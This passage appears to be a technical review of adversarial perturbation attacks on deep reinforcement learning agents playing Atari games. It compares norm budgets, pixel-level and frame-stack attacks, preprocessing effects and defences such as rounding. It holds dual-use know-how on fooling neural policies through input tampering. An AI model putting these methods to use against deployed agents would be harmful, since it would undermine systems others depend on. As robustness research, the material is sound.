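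Li and colleagues also measured the share of decisions at which the agent chose the same action with and without the perturbation. On MsPacman this share was 0.02 per cent or less under all three attacks, yet the returns were 982, 519 and 222. The extra damage from FGSM and PGD therefore can't have come from changing more actions, and must have come largely from which actions replaced the preferred ones. The smallest perturbation probably leads to the second-best action, which may score nearly as well, while a larger one can lead to a worse action. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

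Their own method trains a network to produce perturbations. One version, which aims for the action with the lowest Q-value, also changed every action on MsPacman. It cut the return to 210 with a PSNR of 16.3 decibels, which corresponds to about a third of the Carlini-Wagner attack's MSE. If those PSNRs are comparable, the Carlini-Wagner perturbation was much larger than the smallest one that would have worked. The Carlini-Wagner search can stop too early or settle in a poor local optimum, so its result is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest perturbation.

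Li and colleagues also combine damage and concealment in one score by adding 0.5 times the share of the possible loss in return, 0.49 times the share of unchanged actions, and 0.01 times the PSNR in decibels. Ten decibels of PSNR therefore add as much to the score as a fifth of the possible loss. On Pong, the Carlini-Wagner attack and FGSM tie at 0.56, although the agent lost every point under FGSM and won a few under Carlini-Wagner. Slight changes to the weights could put either attack ahead.

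### Altering only a few pixels

Another way to make an attack small is to limit how many values it changes. The L0 "norm" counts the nonzero entries of a perturbation. It isn't a true norm, because doubling every change leaves the count the same.

An L0 limit of k is stricter than an L1 budget of k, which allows every perturbation the L0 limit allows and more. For example, an L1 budget of 1 allows one value to switch fully from black to white, but it also allows all 28,224 values in the stack to change by 0.000035 each.

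The Jacobian saliency map attack, which Papernot and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2016, chooses pixels using the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every network output with respect to every input value. Suppose the attacker wants a Pong agent to move down. If brightening a pixel raises the output for "down" and lowers the sum of the other outputs, the pixel's score is the product of the sizes of those two slopes. All other pixels score zero.

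If brightening one pixel raises "down" at a rate of 0.3 and lowers the rest at 0.2, its score is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. A second pixel that raises "down" at 0.5 but also raises the other outputs scores zero. The attacker moves the best pixel towards its limit, recomputes all the slopes, and repeats until the agent chooses "down" or the allowed number of pixels runs out. The published version works on pairs of pixels. Recomputing the slopes avoids much of the error in the single-step L1 attack, which uses only the gradient at the clean input.

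Qu and colleagues used no gradients in their 2019 attacks on six Atari games. Their attacker sees only the agent's action probabilities and uses a genetic algorithm to find which pixels to change. The algorithm starts with ten candidates, each a list of pixel positions and values, keeps the best, and mixes and mutates them to make new ones. A candidate's score is the highest probability among the other actions minus the probability of the preferred action, which is the Carlini-Wagner penalty with its sign reversed. The search stops when the score is positive, because the agent's action has then changed.

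The attacker could alter between one and ten pixels, to any grey level, and attacked only decisions at which the agent was relatively sure of its action. Altering one pixel cut the return by more than half for all four Breakout policies, and altering two reduced a DQN's return on Qbert from 10,000 to 0. On most of the games, altering four pixels or fewer almost completely defeated the agents. It is unclear from the paper whether the attacker altered a pixel in one frame of the stack or in all four, but even if it was all four, changing four pixels gives an L1 norm of at most 16, which is below the budget of 28.2 at ε = 0.001.

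These counts are also upper limits. There are about 1.8 million ways to change a single pixel in an 84 by 84 frame, counting every position and new value, and the attacker could try at most 400 candidates per decision. An exhaustive search might succeed with one pixel where this search needed three. On some frames, the perturbation from the previously attacked frame worked again without any search.

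Qu and colleagues call such attacks "practically imperceptible", although even one white pixel on a plain background is easy to see.

### Do similarity scores put attacks on an equal footing?

MSE and PSNR are the L2 norm in other units, so they inherit its blindness to where the changes fall. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images patch by patch. For patches with means μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂², and covariance σ₁₂, it is

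SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)),

where the constants C₁ and C₂, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for values between 0 and 1, prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1, and the score for the image is the average over all patches.

Brightening a plain patch with a value of 0.4 by 0.05 gives an SSIM of 0.99. Raising half the pixels and lowering the other half by 0.05 in a chessboard pattern gives an SSIM of 0.26, although the MSE is 0.0025 and the PSNR is 26 decibels in both cases. FGSM's fine noise therefore lowers SSIM sharply on the plain backgrounds that fill many Atari frames.

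SSIM barely changes when an attack adds a false ball. If four adjacent pixels on a plain background brighten by 0.6 and the patches measure 7 by 7, only about 1 per cent of the patches contain any change. The average SSIM therefore cannot fall below roughly 0.99, although a player would see a second ball at once. The PSNR is about 37 decibels, the same as if every pixel in the frame changed by less than four grey levels.

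In 2026, He and colleagues used MSE and SSIM to argue that their temporal attack is better hidden than rival attacks. They trained their perturbation network on a loss that adds the L2 size of the perturbation to a penalty for failing to produce the desired action. This resembles the Carlini-Wagner objective, but the network learns the trade-off once, over many recorded games, and then produces each perturbation in a single pass. They set an L2 limit of 1.5 on Atari. Spread over a full stack of frames, this limit corresponds to a typical change of 2.3 grey levels per pixel and a PSNR of 41 decibels.

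The attack by He and colleagues reduced a DQN's return on Breakout from 356 to 6.6, compared with 34.3 for FGSM and 43.3 for EDGE, a method that uses the Carlini-Wagner attack. From sample frames of Pong and Chopper Command, they conclude that their own perturbations are minimal, while frames from the other attacks differ visibly from the originals. But their other observations imply that MSE is a poor guide to what is visible. They write that EDGE masks its perturbations effectively despite a much higher MSE, and that a rival attack based on a generative network looks natural, with a higher SSIM, despite a large gap in MSE.

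The unequal MSEs also undermine the comparison of returns. Two perturbations of the same input with equal L2 norms must have equal MSEs, so these attacks had different L2 sizes, and the returns reflect size as well as method. The black-box results need particular caution because, in the table for Qbert, every black-box average matches the white-box average to two decimal places, for all nine attacks and all four agents. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce such a match.

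He and colleagues also ran two automatic detectors on 1,000 attacked frames per method. On Pong, one detector flagged 83 per cent of the frames attacked with FGSM, 63 per cent with EDGE and 45 per cent with their own method. Detection tests concealment more directly than MSE does, but these rates mean little without the share of clean frames that the detector wrongly flags.

Experimenters could use similarity scores to compare attacks fairly by running every attack at several sizes and comparing returns at the same score. For MSE, this amounts to setting an L2 budget. For attacks that look for the smallest change, the average score also depends on the method of averaging. The two Pong perturbations of size 0.4 and 0.0025 have PSNRs of 52.5 and 96.5 decibels over a full stack, which average 74.5. Averaging their MSEs and then converting to PSNR gives 55.5.

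### Would a person notice?

Korkmaz objects to using Lp norms as a measure of what people can see. On five Atari games, she compared the Carlini-Wagner attack with six ordinary image changes: brightness and contrast, blur, rotation, small shifts, compression artefacts and a slight change of perspective. These changes require no knowledge of the agent's weights. She measured visibility with LPIPS, a distance between the activations that two images produce in a trained vision network. LPIPS tends to agree with human judgements of similarity.

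The agent scored lower under ordinary changes to the frames than under the Carlini-Wagner attack in 24 of the 30 combinations of game and change, though often by less than the margin of error. In 27 of the 30, the ordinary change also kept the frames closer to the originals than the attack did, as measured by LPIPS. On Riverraid, the agent's return was 1,168 under the Carlini-Wagner attack, at an LPIPS distance of 0.27, and 486 under the change of perspective, at a distance of 0.04.

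An Lp budget excludes most of these changes. Few players would notice a frame shifted by one pixel, but the shift changes the values along every edge in the image. If an object differs from its background by 0.6, the shift has an L-infinity norm of at least 0.6, about 150 times the common budget of 1/255.

Korkmaz calls her own changes visually imperceptible, but some are less subtle than that. The setting for Pong multiplies each value by 1.7 and adds 40. An offset of that size implies a scale from 0 to 255, on which a grey of 110 becomes a near-white 227. The setting for Riverraid turns the same grey black. LPIPS gives both changes a distance of about 0.2, less than it gives the Carlini-Wagner attack on the same games, which suggests that a measure developed on photographs may not suit Atari frames either. The evidence is stronger for small shifts, rotations and changes of perspective.

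The objection matters most for agents trained to resist perturbations within a norm budget. Korkmaz tested two such training methods, SA-DDQN and RADIAL. The results were mixed at the settings used for ordinary agents. On BankHeist, for example, blur barely affected an SA-DDQN agent but ruined an ordinary one. When she varied the settings, brightness offsets between 3 and 20 caused a near-total collapse in an agent trained against attacks but hardly affected an ordinary agent. This fits an earlier finding in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) that minimal perturbations for the specially trained agents were concentrated at lower spatial frequencies than those for ordinary agents, meaning broad, gradual variations across the image. A change in overall brightness is the broadest such variation. In this case, the shape of the smallest perturbation reveals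 a weakness that measuring the return at a fixed epsilon would miss.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, take the objection further. In a driving simulator, an L-infinity attack with a budget of 15/255 covers the image in visible noise but leaves the pedestrians in place. Their own attack uses an image generator to remove the pedestrians, and it lowered rewards by more than half in various environments. They also reply to Korkmaz that her ordinary changes can either be cleaned up by diffusion-based defences or be seen by people.

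Realism is much harder to check than the size of a perturbation. Sun and colleagues call a perturbed frame realistic if it lies close to some frame that the game could produce. They concede that this is hard to verify because the set of such frames is usually unknown, so they instead use the error of a network trained to reconstruct normal frames. Their formal definition of realism still measures closeness with an L2 norm.

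Anyone with the original and perturbed frames can subtract one from the other to check that an attack stayed within a norm budget. The budget also makes proofs possible. RADIAL computes upper and lower bounds on each Q-value over every perturbation within the budget. If the lower bound for "up" exceeds the upper bounds for all other actions, no perturbation within the budget can change the move. To give the same guarantee for "all frames that look the same to a person", someone would first have to define that set mathematically.

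Such proofs complement attacks that search for the smallest change. If a Carlini-Wagner attack changes an action with an L2 perturbation of 0.4, and a proof shows that no L2 perturbation smaller than 0.1 can change it, the smallest perturbation that changes the action is between 0.1 and 0.4.

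## Where in the preprocessing is the budget measured?

Subtracting the clean frame from the perturbed one shows whether the perturbation is within its budget only if both frames come from the same preprocessing stage. An Atari screen has 100,800 colour values and a preprocessed frame has 7,056 greyscale values, so the same attack has different norms at the two stages.

Most papers measure the budget at the last stage, on the array that enters the network. Huang and colleagues write that their attacker changes the policy's "raw input", but the d in their budget formulas is the number of values in the stack of downscaled greyscale frames. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) and *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Stalder and colleagues, 2019) also add their perturbations to greyscale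 frames of 84 by 84. Measuring the budget here assumes an attacker who can reach the frame after preprocessing and write any decimal number into it.

### Where the attacker sits

In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017), Behzadan and Munir describe a man in the middle who alters each frame on its way from the environment to the agent. This frame could be either the colour screen or the preprocessed grey frame. The attacker intercepts the colour screen if the preprocessing belongs to the agent, as in the 2015 DQN, and the grey frame if the preprocessing is a wrapper around the environment, as in Gymnasium.

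Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that an attacker might in practice plant a virus in the software that processes camera images or in the simulator that draws the scene, or alter images as they travel over a wireless link. A virus in the simulator would act on the screen, while one in the image-processing software might reach the neural network's input. Where the attacker makes the change determines how fine it can be.

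| Where the attacker writes | Values per frame | Smallest possible change |
|---|---|---|
| The console's own graphics | 33,600 pixels, each in one of 128 colours | A jump to another colour in the palette |
| The emulator's colour image | 100,800 | One level out of 255 in red, green or blue |
| A preprocessed frame in 8-bit form | 7,056 | One grey level |
| The network's input in decimal form | 7,056 | No practical minimum |

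Some software skips the colour image. In the Farama Foundation's Gymnasium code, the emulator supplies a grey screen directly when greyscale output is on, so an attacker who intercepts the frame before it is resized has 33,600 values to work with instead of 100,800.

### One grey level on the screen

Both Gymnasium and Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers* shrink the frame by area averaging. Each new pixel covers 2.5 rows and about 1.9 columns of the screen, or 4.76 original pixels, so an original pixel wholly inside it has a weight of 21 per cent in the average.

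The table starts from a plain patch of the brick red used earlier. It shows what several one-level changes become after the luminance formula, the averaging and the division by 255, ignoring any rounding.

| Change on the screen | Change in the new pixel, in grey levels | Change on the 0 to 1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| All three colours up by 1 across the patch | 1 | 0.0039 |
| All three colours up by 1 in one old pixel | 0.21 | 0.0008 |
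| Red up by 1 in one old pixel | 0.06 | 0.0002 |
| Alternate old pixels up and down by 1, like a chessboard | At most 0.01 | 0.00004 |

The perturbations in the first and last rows have the same L-infinity norm on the screen, but averaging leaves one intact and removes at least 99 per cent of the other. An attacker can avoid this reduction by computing the gradient through the preprocessing. The gradient for a red value is the new pixel's gradient multiplied by 0.299 and by the old pixel's share of the area. The gradients for green and blue differ only in their luminance weights. All three have the same sign, so FGSM on the screen moves the three colours in the same direction, along with any neighbouring old pixels that feed the same new pixel.

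None of these steps can enlarge an L-infinity perturbation. A maximum, or a weighted average whose weights add up to 1, never changes by more than the largest change among its inputs. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of ε on the network's input can therefore do anything that an attacker with the same ε on the screen can do.

The reverse doesn't hold, partly because of clipping. Pure red (255, 0, 0) has a grey value of 76, so an attacker with a budget of ten levels in the preprocessed frame can brighten or darken it by the full ten. On the screen, red is already at its maximum and green and blue are at their minimum. An attacker with the same budget there can brighten the grey by only 7 levels, by raising green and blue, or darken it by 3, by lowering red.

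Taking the maximum over two frames adds another obstacle. If a pixel has a grey value of 110 in both frames, raising it in either frame raises the result, but lowering the result requires a change in both. If a bright object appears only in the first frame, small changes to the dark pixels at the same position in the second have no effect. Two colour frames contain 201,600 values, which feed into one preprocessed frame of 7,056, and a large share of them may have no influence on the network at any given moment.

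Because the preprocessing can't enlarge an L-infinity change, a robustness proof for the network's input also holds for changes of the same size to the colour screen. Fischer and colleagues trained agents to make such proofs possible and searched for the largest L-infinity perturbation that provably leaves the action unchanged. Its size averaged 1.08 grey levels on Pong and 2.03 on Freeway, compared with at most 0.001 for ordinary DQNs on the five games they tested. Since the Pong average is so close to 1, some decisions there may lack a guarantee against even a one-level change.

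### Patterns that no screen could produce

An attacker who writes to the network's input can also create frames that no screen could produce, such as a single white pixel on a black background. Qu and colleagues use one-pixel attacks of this kind, and their figure of 0.01 per cent means one of the 7,056 input values. To make that input pixel fully white by changing the screen, the attacker has to whiten every screen pixel it covers. These include a row shared with the input pixel directly above or below, which then brightens by 20 per cent of the full range. Whitening only one screen pixel brightens an input pixel by at most 21 per cent.

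FGSM has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose it would raise one new pixel by a full grey level and lower the one below it by the same amount. If the two share a row of old pixels, any change to that row moves both in the same direction. The screen attacker does best for both by leaving the shared row unchanged, which gives each new pixel 80 per cent of the intended change. Shared columns reduce this further in many places.

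An attacker limited to the console's palette faces much larger gaps. Suppose the darkest colour after black has a grey level of 15. Changing one old pixel from black to that colour brightens the new pixel by about 3 levels, so the console could not produce a frame that, after preprocessing, has half the pixels of a black background brightened by one level. A budget of 1/255 on the network's input therefore permits almost no change that the console could draw on such a background.

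### How resolution alters L2 and L1 budgets

Under the 2017 matching rule, an L-infinity budget stays the same at every resolution, while L2 and L1 budgets grow with √d and d respectively. The table shows the budgets for a single frame at ε = 0.01. The smallest frame size in the table is the one used by the Pong agent in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* by Kos and Song (2017).

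| Frame | d | √d | L-infinity budget | L2 budget | L1 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 by 42, grey | 1,764 | 42 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 17.6 |
| 84 by 84, grey | 7,056 | 84 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 70.6 |
| 210 by 160, grey | 33,600 | 183 | 0.01 | 1.83 | 336 |
| 210 by 160, colour | 100,800 | 317 | 0.01 | 3.17 | 1,008 |

If a paper reported an L2 budget of 0.84 without the frame size, readers couldn't tell how strong the perturbation was. Spread evenly, that budget allows a change of 5.1 grey levels per value at 42 by 42, 2.6 at 84 by 84, and 0.7 on the colour screen.

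Scaling the budget with the rule roughly preserves what the attacker can do. At ε = 0.001, the L1 budget for one preprocessed frame is 7.06, enough to switch seven pixels from black to white. The rule gives 100.8 for the colour screen. Switching one screen pixel uses 3 units of the budget, one for each colour, so the attacker can switch 33 of them, which cover the area of about seven preprocessed pixels. Without the scaling, a budget of 7.06 on the colour screen would be enough to switch only half the area of one preprocessed pixel.

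The match isn't exact, because L2 and L1 attackers can exploit the luminance weights. Green has a weight of 0.587 in the grey value and blue has 0.114. Until green reaches its limit, an L1 attacker who changes only green gets 76 per cent more change in grey per unit of budget than one who changes the three colours equally. Under L2, the best mixture of colours gives 16 per cent more than equal changes. An L-infinity attacker gains nothing, because the norm bounds each colour separately and changing blue less doesn't allow a larger change in green.

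### Value scale and grey levels

A budget also needs a stated value scale, because every norm of the same perturbation is 255 times larger on a scale from 0 to 255 than on one from 0 to 1. Xiao and colleagues state in a footnote that their budgets use a scale from 0 to 1.

Tekgul and Marchal use both scales in one paper. Their main Atari experiments use an ε of up to 0.01 on frames scaled to 0–1, while a side experiment on photographs uses an ε of 10 on pixel values that reach about 250. The second ε is a thousand times the first, but in grey levels the budgets are 2.55 and 10, so the second is only about four times as large.

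Stable-Baselines3's Atari wrapper, like Gymnasium's by default, keeps pixel values between 0 and 255, so an experimenter who wants to apply an ε of 0.01 defined on a 0-to-1 scale has to divide the frames by 255 first or multiply ε by 255.

Grey levels make the published L-infinity budgets easier to compare.

| Budget on the 0 to 1 scale | Grey levels | FGSM change after rounding to whole levels |
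|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 1/255 (0.0039) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.004 | 1.02 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 1.28 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2.55 | 3 |
| 3/255 (0.0118) | 3 | 3 |
| 25/255 (0.098) | 25 | 25 |

Fischer and colleagues chose a budget of 0.004 as roughly one grey level. Xiao and colleagues used 0.005 and 0.01, and Kos and Song used both of those values and 0.001. A budget of 25/255 is about 98 times 0.001 and nearly equals the 0.1 that Li and colleagues gave for FGSM in 2023.

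### Rounding after the attack

If the clean frame holds whole grey levels, rounding the attacked frame to the nearest level removes every change smaller than half a level, or about 0.002. Rounding would therefore erase the 2017 attacks at ε = 0.001 and those Kos and Song ran at the same ε to test how often an attacker needs to intervene. Both sets of results show how sensitive the networks are, but the attacks threaten only an agent whose input an attacker can set to values between whole grey levels.

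A change of one grey level is often enough to make an agent fail. Fischer and colleagues report that a single FGSM step of 0.004 cut an ordinary DQN's return from 33 to 0 on Freeway and from 222 to 17 on Bank Heist. That step is 1.02 grey levels, so rounding it to 1 would weaken the perturbation by only 2 per cent. They did not test a rounded version, but such a small reduction would be unlikely to restore the agent's return.

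Rounding to 8-bit values can also push an attack over its budget. At ε = 0.01, FGSM moves each pixel by 2.55 levels, which rounds to 3, or 0.0118. To stay within 0.01 on 8-bit frames, an attacker can move each pixel by at most 2 levels, or 0.0078.

The method of conversion also matters. NumPy, the numerical library that Gymnasium uses, drops the fraction when it converts decimals to 8-bit numbers. A pixel that FGSM raises from 110 to 110.26 returns to 110, but one that it lowers from 110 to 109.74 becomes 109. Using this conversion to test the attack at 0.001 would turn about half of its changes into changes of a full level. Gymnasium itself avoids the problem because its frames already hold whole numbers at that point.

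The attacked frame has to be clipped to the valid pixel range before it is converted to 8-bit integers. Tekgul and Marchal's printed algorithm limits the perturbation to ε but has no step that keeps the attacked frame between 0 and 1, so a black pixel can become slightly negative. A network with decimal inputs receives that negative number unchanged, but in an 8-bit frame, −1 can wrap round to 255 and turn the pixel white.

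Rounding to whole levels should do little harm to ordinary play. It moves a value by at most 0.002, and Kos and Song found that uniform random noise of up to 0.02 on every frame had little effect on their Pong agent.

Coarser rounding can stop larger attacks. In *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization*, Luu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) replaced each input value with the nearest of four permitted levels, learned separately for each position in the input. They compared this with bit-depth reduction, which uses evenly spaced levels. If those levels are 0, 85, 170 and 255, a pixel at 110 becomes 85 both before and after an attacker adds 3, but a pixel at 126 becomes 85 before the attack and 170 after it. The budget applies before the rounding, so the change that reaches the network can be zero or far larger than the budget.

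The table gives their returns on Freeway under an L-infinity attack with ten gradient steps. Each figure averages ten runs of 20 episodes.

| Agent | No attack | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 33.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DQN with evenly spaced levels | 33.2 | 32.7 | 27.8 |
| DQN with four learned levels | 33.5 | 32.9 | 28.1 |

The protection has limits. On Pong at 10/255, the agent with evenly spaced levels lost every point and the one with learned levels scored −20.3. The agent with learned levels also trained on coarse frames from the start, so its returns don't show how rounding frames would affect an existing agent.

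The attack may also have been weaker than it appears. A rounding step has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient computed through it gives the attacker no direction to follow, a problem called obfuscated gradients. An attacker can get around this by computing the gradient as if the rounding step left values unchanged. Luu and colleagues describe training their learned levels this way, but they also count the difficulty of differentiating through such steps as an advantage of the defence. They took bit-depth reduction from feature squeezing, a defence for image classifiers. Tekgul and Marchal note that detectors based on feature squeezing failed against attackers who tailored their perturbations to those detectors.

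## Does the budget cover a frame, a stack or an episode?

Because successive stacks overlap, each preprocessed frame enters the network four times. If decision 1 uses frames 1 to 4, frame 4 is the newest frame in that stack and the oldest in the stack for decision 4. An attacker who computes a new perturbation for the whole stack at every decision can therefore perturb frame 4 in four different ways. One of its pixels might be 0.001 too bright at decision 1 and 0.001 too dark at decision 2, even though the original frame is the same.

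An attacker who perturbs the whole stack has to rewrite frames that the agent already holds in memory. An attacker who intercepts frames on their way to the agent can change only the newest one, which holds 7,056 of the stack's 28,224 values. The agent stores the altered frame, so the perturbation stays in the input for three more decisions, whether or not it still harms the agent's performance.

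### Five decisions under each attack

The made-up gradient from the earlier norm comparison, with slopes of average size 0.01, can show how much the difference matters. Suppose the slopes are equally steep in all four frames, the attack begins at decision 1, and a perturbation keeps half its effect once its frame is no longer the newest. The table gives the estimated rise in loss under an L-infinity budget of 0.001 and the matching L2 budget of 0.168. The newest-frame attacker can apply the full budget to every new frame.

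| Decision | Frames in the stack | Frames altered by the newest-frame attacker | L-infinity, whole stack | L-infinity, newest frame | L2, whole stack | L2, newest frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | 4 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 2–5 | 4–5 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 3–6 | 4–6 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 4–7 | 4–7 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 5–8 | 5–8 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

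Under L-infinity, an attacker who perturbs only the newest frame controls a quarter as many values as a whole-stack attacker and, at decision 1, raises the loss a quarter as much. The effect grows as perturbed frames accumulate, until all four frames in the stack are perturbed at decision 4. In the earlier Pong example, the loss had to rise by 0.51 before the paddle moved the wrong way. The whole-stack attacker would need a budget of about 0.0018 for that, while the newest-frame attacker would need about 0.0072 at decision 1 or 0.0029 from decision 4 onwards. The best whole-stack attack is always at least as strong as the best newest-frame attack, because a whole-stack attacker can reproduce any newest-frame attack within the same L-infinity budget.

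In the L2 columns, by contrast, the newest-frame attacker starts with half the gain of the whole-stack attacker, because it puts the whole budget into a quarter of the values and moves each of them twice as far. By decision 4 it is ahead, but only because the budget limits each new perturbation separately. The stack then holds four perturbations of size 0.168, with a combined L2 norm of √(4 × 0.168²) = 0.336, twice what the whole-stack attacker may use.

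If the budget applies instead to the stack as the network receives it, the newest-frame attacker can perturb each frame by only 0.084. The gains in the last column then halve, to 0.09 at decision 1 and 0.22 from decision 4 onward. The attacker could also use all 0.168 on frame 4, but then could not perturb the next three frames, because frame 4 would still be in the stack. An L2 budget is therefore ambiguous by a factor of two unless the paper specifies whether it covers a frame or a stack. An L-infinity budget is not ambiguous in this way, because the largest change in a stack is the largest change in any of its frames.

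The assumption that old perturbations keep half their effect is a guess. The network's first layer has separate weights for each of the four positions in the stack, so a perturbation computed for the newest position may do less harm, or even help the agent, once its frame moves to an older position. If the perturbation lost all its effect after that move, the newest-frame gains would stay at their decision 1 values.

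### What experimenters chose

Huang and colleagues perturbed the whole stack, and much of the later work did the same. In *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin argue that the stack is internal to the agent, while an attacker would more plausibly sit between the agent and the game. They also point out that attacking old frames again can break the norm bound in some implementations. If the software writes the perturbed stack back into memory and the attacker adds another 0.001 at each decision, a pixel of frame 4 can end up 0.004 away from its true value.

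Fischer and colleagues attack the stack, though they accept that single-frame attacks fit the setting conceptually. Their main aim is to test defences, and they consider stack attacks more efficient. At test time they use an L-infinity budget of 0.004 and four gradient steps of 0.001 each. They compute the perturbation on whichever network is playing and average each score over 15 games.

This attack cut an ordinary DQN's return from 20.2 to −20.7 on Pong and from 95.9 to −2.8 on Boxing. An agent trained on attacked stacks still scored 15.9 on Pong and 70.3 on Boxing. A variant applied to some agents during training reversed the sign of the step, so that the perturbation strengthened the agent's preferred action. Training then appears to go well, but the agent does worse once the perturbations stop. An ordinary DQN trained this way scored 21.7 on Freeway with no attack at test time, compared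 with 33.0 after normal training.

The stack attack is the cautious choice for testing a defence under L-infinity, because an agent that withstands every perturbation of the stack also withstands every perturbation of the newest frame. It is less suitable for showing that an agent is vulnerable in practice, because we cannot infer from a return of −20.7 under a whole-stack attack what an attacker without access to the agent's memory could achieve.

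Tekgul and Marchal note that the robust Atari agents they downloaded from the 2020 work of Zhang and colleagues take a single frame as input. An attack on the newest frame therefore covers the network's whole input, and a per-frame budget is the same as a per-stack budget.

### How much harm can the newest frame do?

Hussenot and colleagues tested newest-frame attacks in Space Invaders against DQN and Rainbow, a stronger successor that combines several improvements to DQN. They ran five episodes with each of five trained DQN agents and five trained Rainbow agents. At every decision, they computed the gradient for the newest frame only, and the earlier frames already carried their own perturbations.

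They set one epsilon for both L-infinity and L2, using the same matching rule as Huang and colleagues, but on a scale from 0 to 255. An epsilon of at most 0.1 cut the return by more than half, and 0.2 reduced it to that of an agent moving at random. Rounding would erase these changes too. On the scale from 0 to 1, the two epsilons are 0.0004 and 0.0008, below the 0.001 at which Huang and colleagues often halved the return by attacking whole stacks. An attack can therefore be severe without access to the agent's memory, but because the agents and settings differ, the comparison doesn't show that newest-frame attacks are stronger.

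Some attackers may be unable to compute a new perturbation 15 times a second, so Hussenot and colleagues also tested a constant one. They recorded one unattacked episode, averaged the attack gradients over it, scaled the result to the budget and added the same array to every later frame. Under L2, this reduced Rainbow to random play at an epsilon of 1 and DQN at about 2, five to ten times the epsilon needed when the perturbation was recomputed each time. The constant L-infinity attack had little effect, even at about 3 grey levels.

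A newest-frame attacker can also steer an agent rather than merely disrupt it. In the same experiments, perturbations of about 1.5 grey levels pushed DQN into copying Rainbow's moves, and its return rose almost to Rainbow's. The best returns came when more than 95 per cent of its actions matched. A single gradient step, which was enough to ruin the agent's play, was not precise enough for this. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *CopyCAT*, made such steering cheap by preparing one array, or mask, for each action in advance. Each mask δ maximises the average of

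log π(a | newest frame + δ, earlier frames),

where π is the agent's policy and a is the action the attacker wants, over 10,000 recorded frames and within an L-infinity budget. (A further term in the objective controls the mask's L2 size.) During play, the attacker decides which action the agent should take and adds the corresponding mask to the newest frame. The earlier frames in the recordings are clean, whereas in play they carry masks from earlier decisions, possibly for other actions. The method therefore relies on the newest mask outweighing up to three old ones.

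### One perturbation for every frame

A constant perturbation avoids the problem of altering a frame the agent has already seen, because frame 4 carries the same change at all four decisions. Xiao and colleagues came close to this with their sequential attacks, which average the gradient over the first k frames of an episode, compute one perturbation from it and apply that to all later frames. On Pong, k = 10, less than a second of play, was enough for a strong attack. On the driving game Enduro, k = 160 worked better than 10 or 60. They report the returns only as curves, for L-infinity budgets of 0.005 and 0.01.

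Tekgul and Marchal reran this attack alongside whole-stack FGSM and three perturbations computed before play began. Two of these come from a search over one recorded episode, from which they kept only the stacks where the agent's action values differed most. The search goes through these stacks in turn, and whenever the current perturbation fails to change the action, it finds the smallest extra change that does, adds it and limits the result to epsilon. It stops when the perturbation changes the action on 95 per cent of the stacks.

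One version, UAP-S, allows a different perturbation for each of the four positions in the stack, while the other, UAP-O, averages the four so that every position gets the same one. If the search produces changes to a pixel of 0.004, 0.002, −0.001 and 0.003 in the four frames, UAP-O changes it by 0.002 in all of them. The third precomputed perturbation is a version of the attack by Xiao and colleagues that works for every episode. The table gives a DQN's average return over ten episodes at an L-infinity budget of 0.01.

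| Attack | Perturbation | Pong | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.0 | 34.0 |
| FGSM | New for the whole stack at each decision | −21.0 | 0.0 |
| Xiao and colleagues' attack | One per episode | −20.0 | 2.0 |
| The same attack, precomputed | One for all episodes | −21.0 | 0.5 |
| UAP-S | One for all episodes, different in each stack position | −21.0 | 2.1 |
| UAP-O | One for all episodes, identical on every frame | −19.8 | 4.0 |

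At this budget nearly every attack reduces the return to the bottom of the scale, so the table is little help in judging how much FGSM gains from its extra freedom. The attacks differ more at smaller budgets, where FGSM was the most effective. UAP-S more than halved the return in every experiment at budgets of 0.004 and above, and Tekgul and Marchal call UAP-O effective from 0.006.

These results conflict with the failure of the constant L-infinity attack on Space Invaders, since 0.006 is only 1.5 grey levels. The games and methods differ. A search that keeps correcting the perturbation until it works on 95 per cent of stacks may find a perturbation that averaging gradients misses. But the precomputed version of Xiao and colleagues' attack also averages gradients, and it reduced the Pong score to −21.

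It can use a separate perturbation for each stack position, which the constant attack on Space Invaders could not. So can UAP-S, but with ordinary, overlapping stacks the attacker would again have to rewrite frames in the agent's memory. Frame 4, for example, would need the perturbation for the newest position at decision 1 and the one for the second-newest position at decision 2. Tekgul and Marchal say that UAP-S can add its perturbations to frames as they arrive. That works if stacks don't overlap, and they do describe an agent that builds a stack at every fourth observation. With the overlapping stacks of the 2015 DQN, only UAP-O avoids rewriting stored frames.

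Tekgul and Marchal timed FGSM at 1.3 milliseconds per perturbation for the Pong DQN, well within the 16 milliseconds available between emulator frames. FGSM is therefore fast enough for a real-time attacker, but the need to rewrite memory rules it out. Adding a precomputed perturbation took 0.027 milliseconds. The original attack by Xiao and colleagues needed 5.3 seconds to compute its perturbation, and during that time the game has to pause or go on without an attack.

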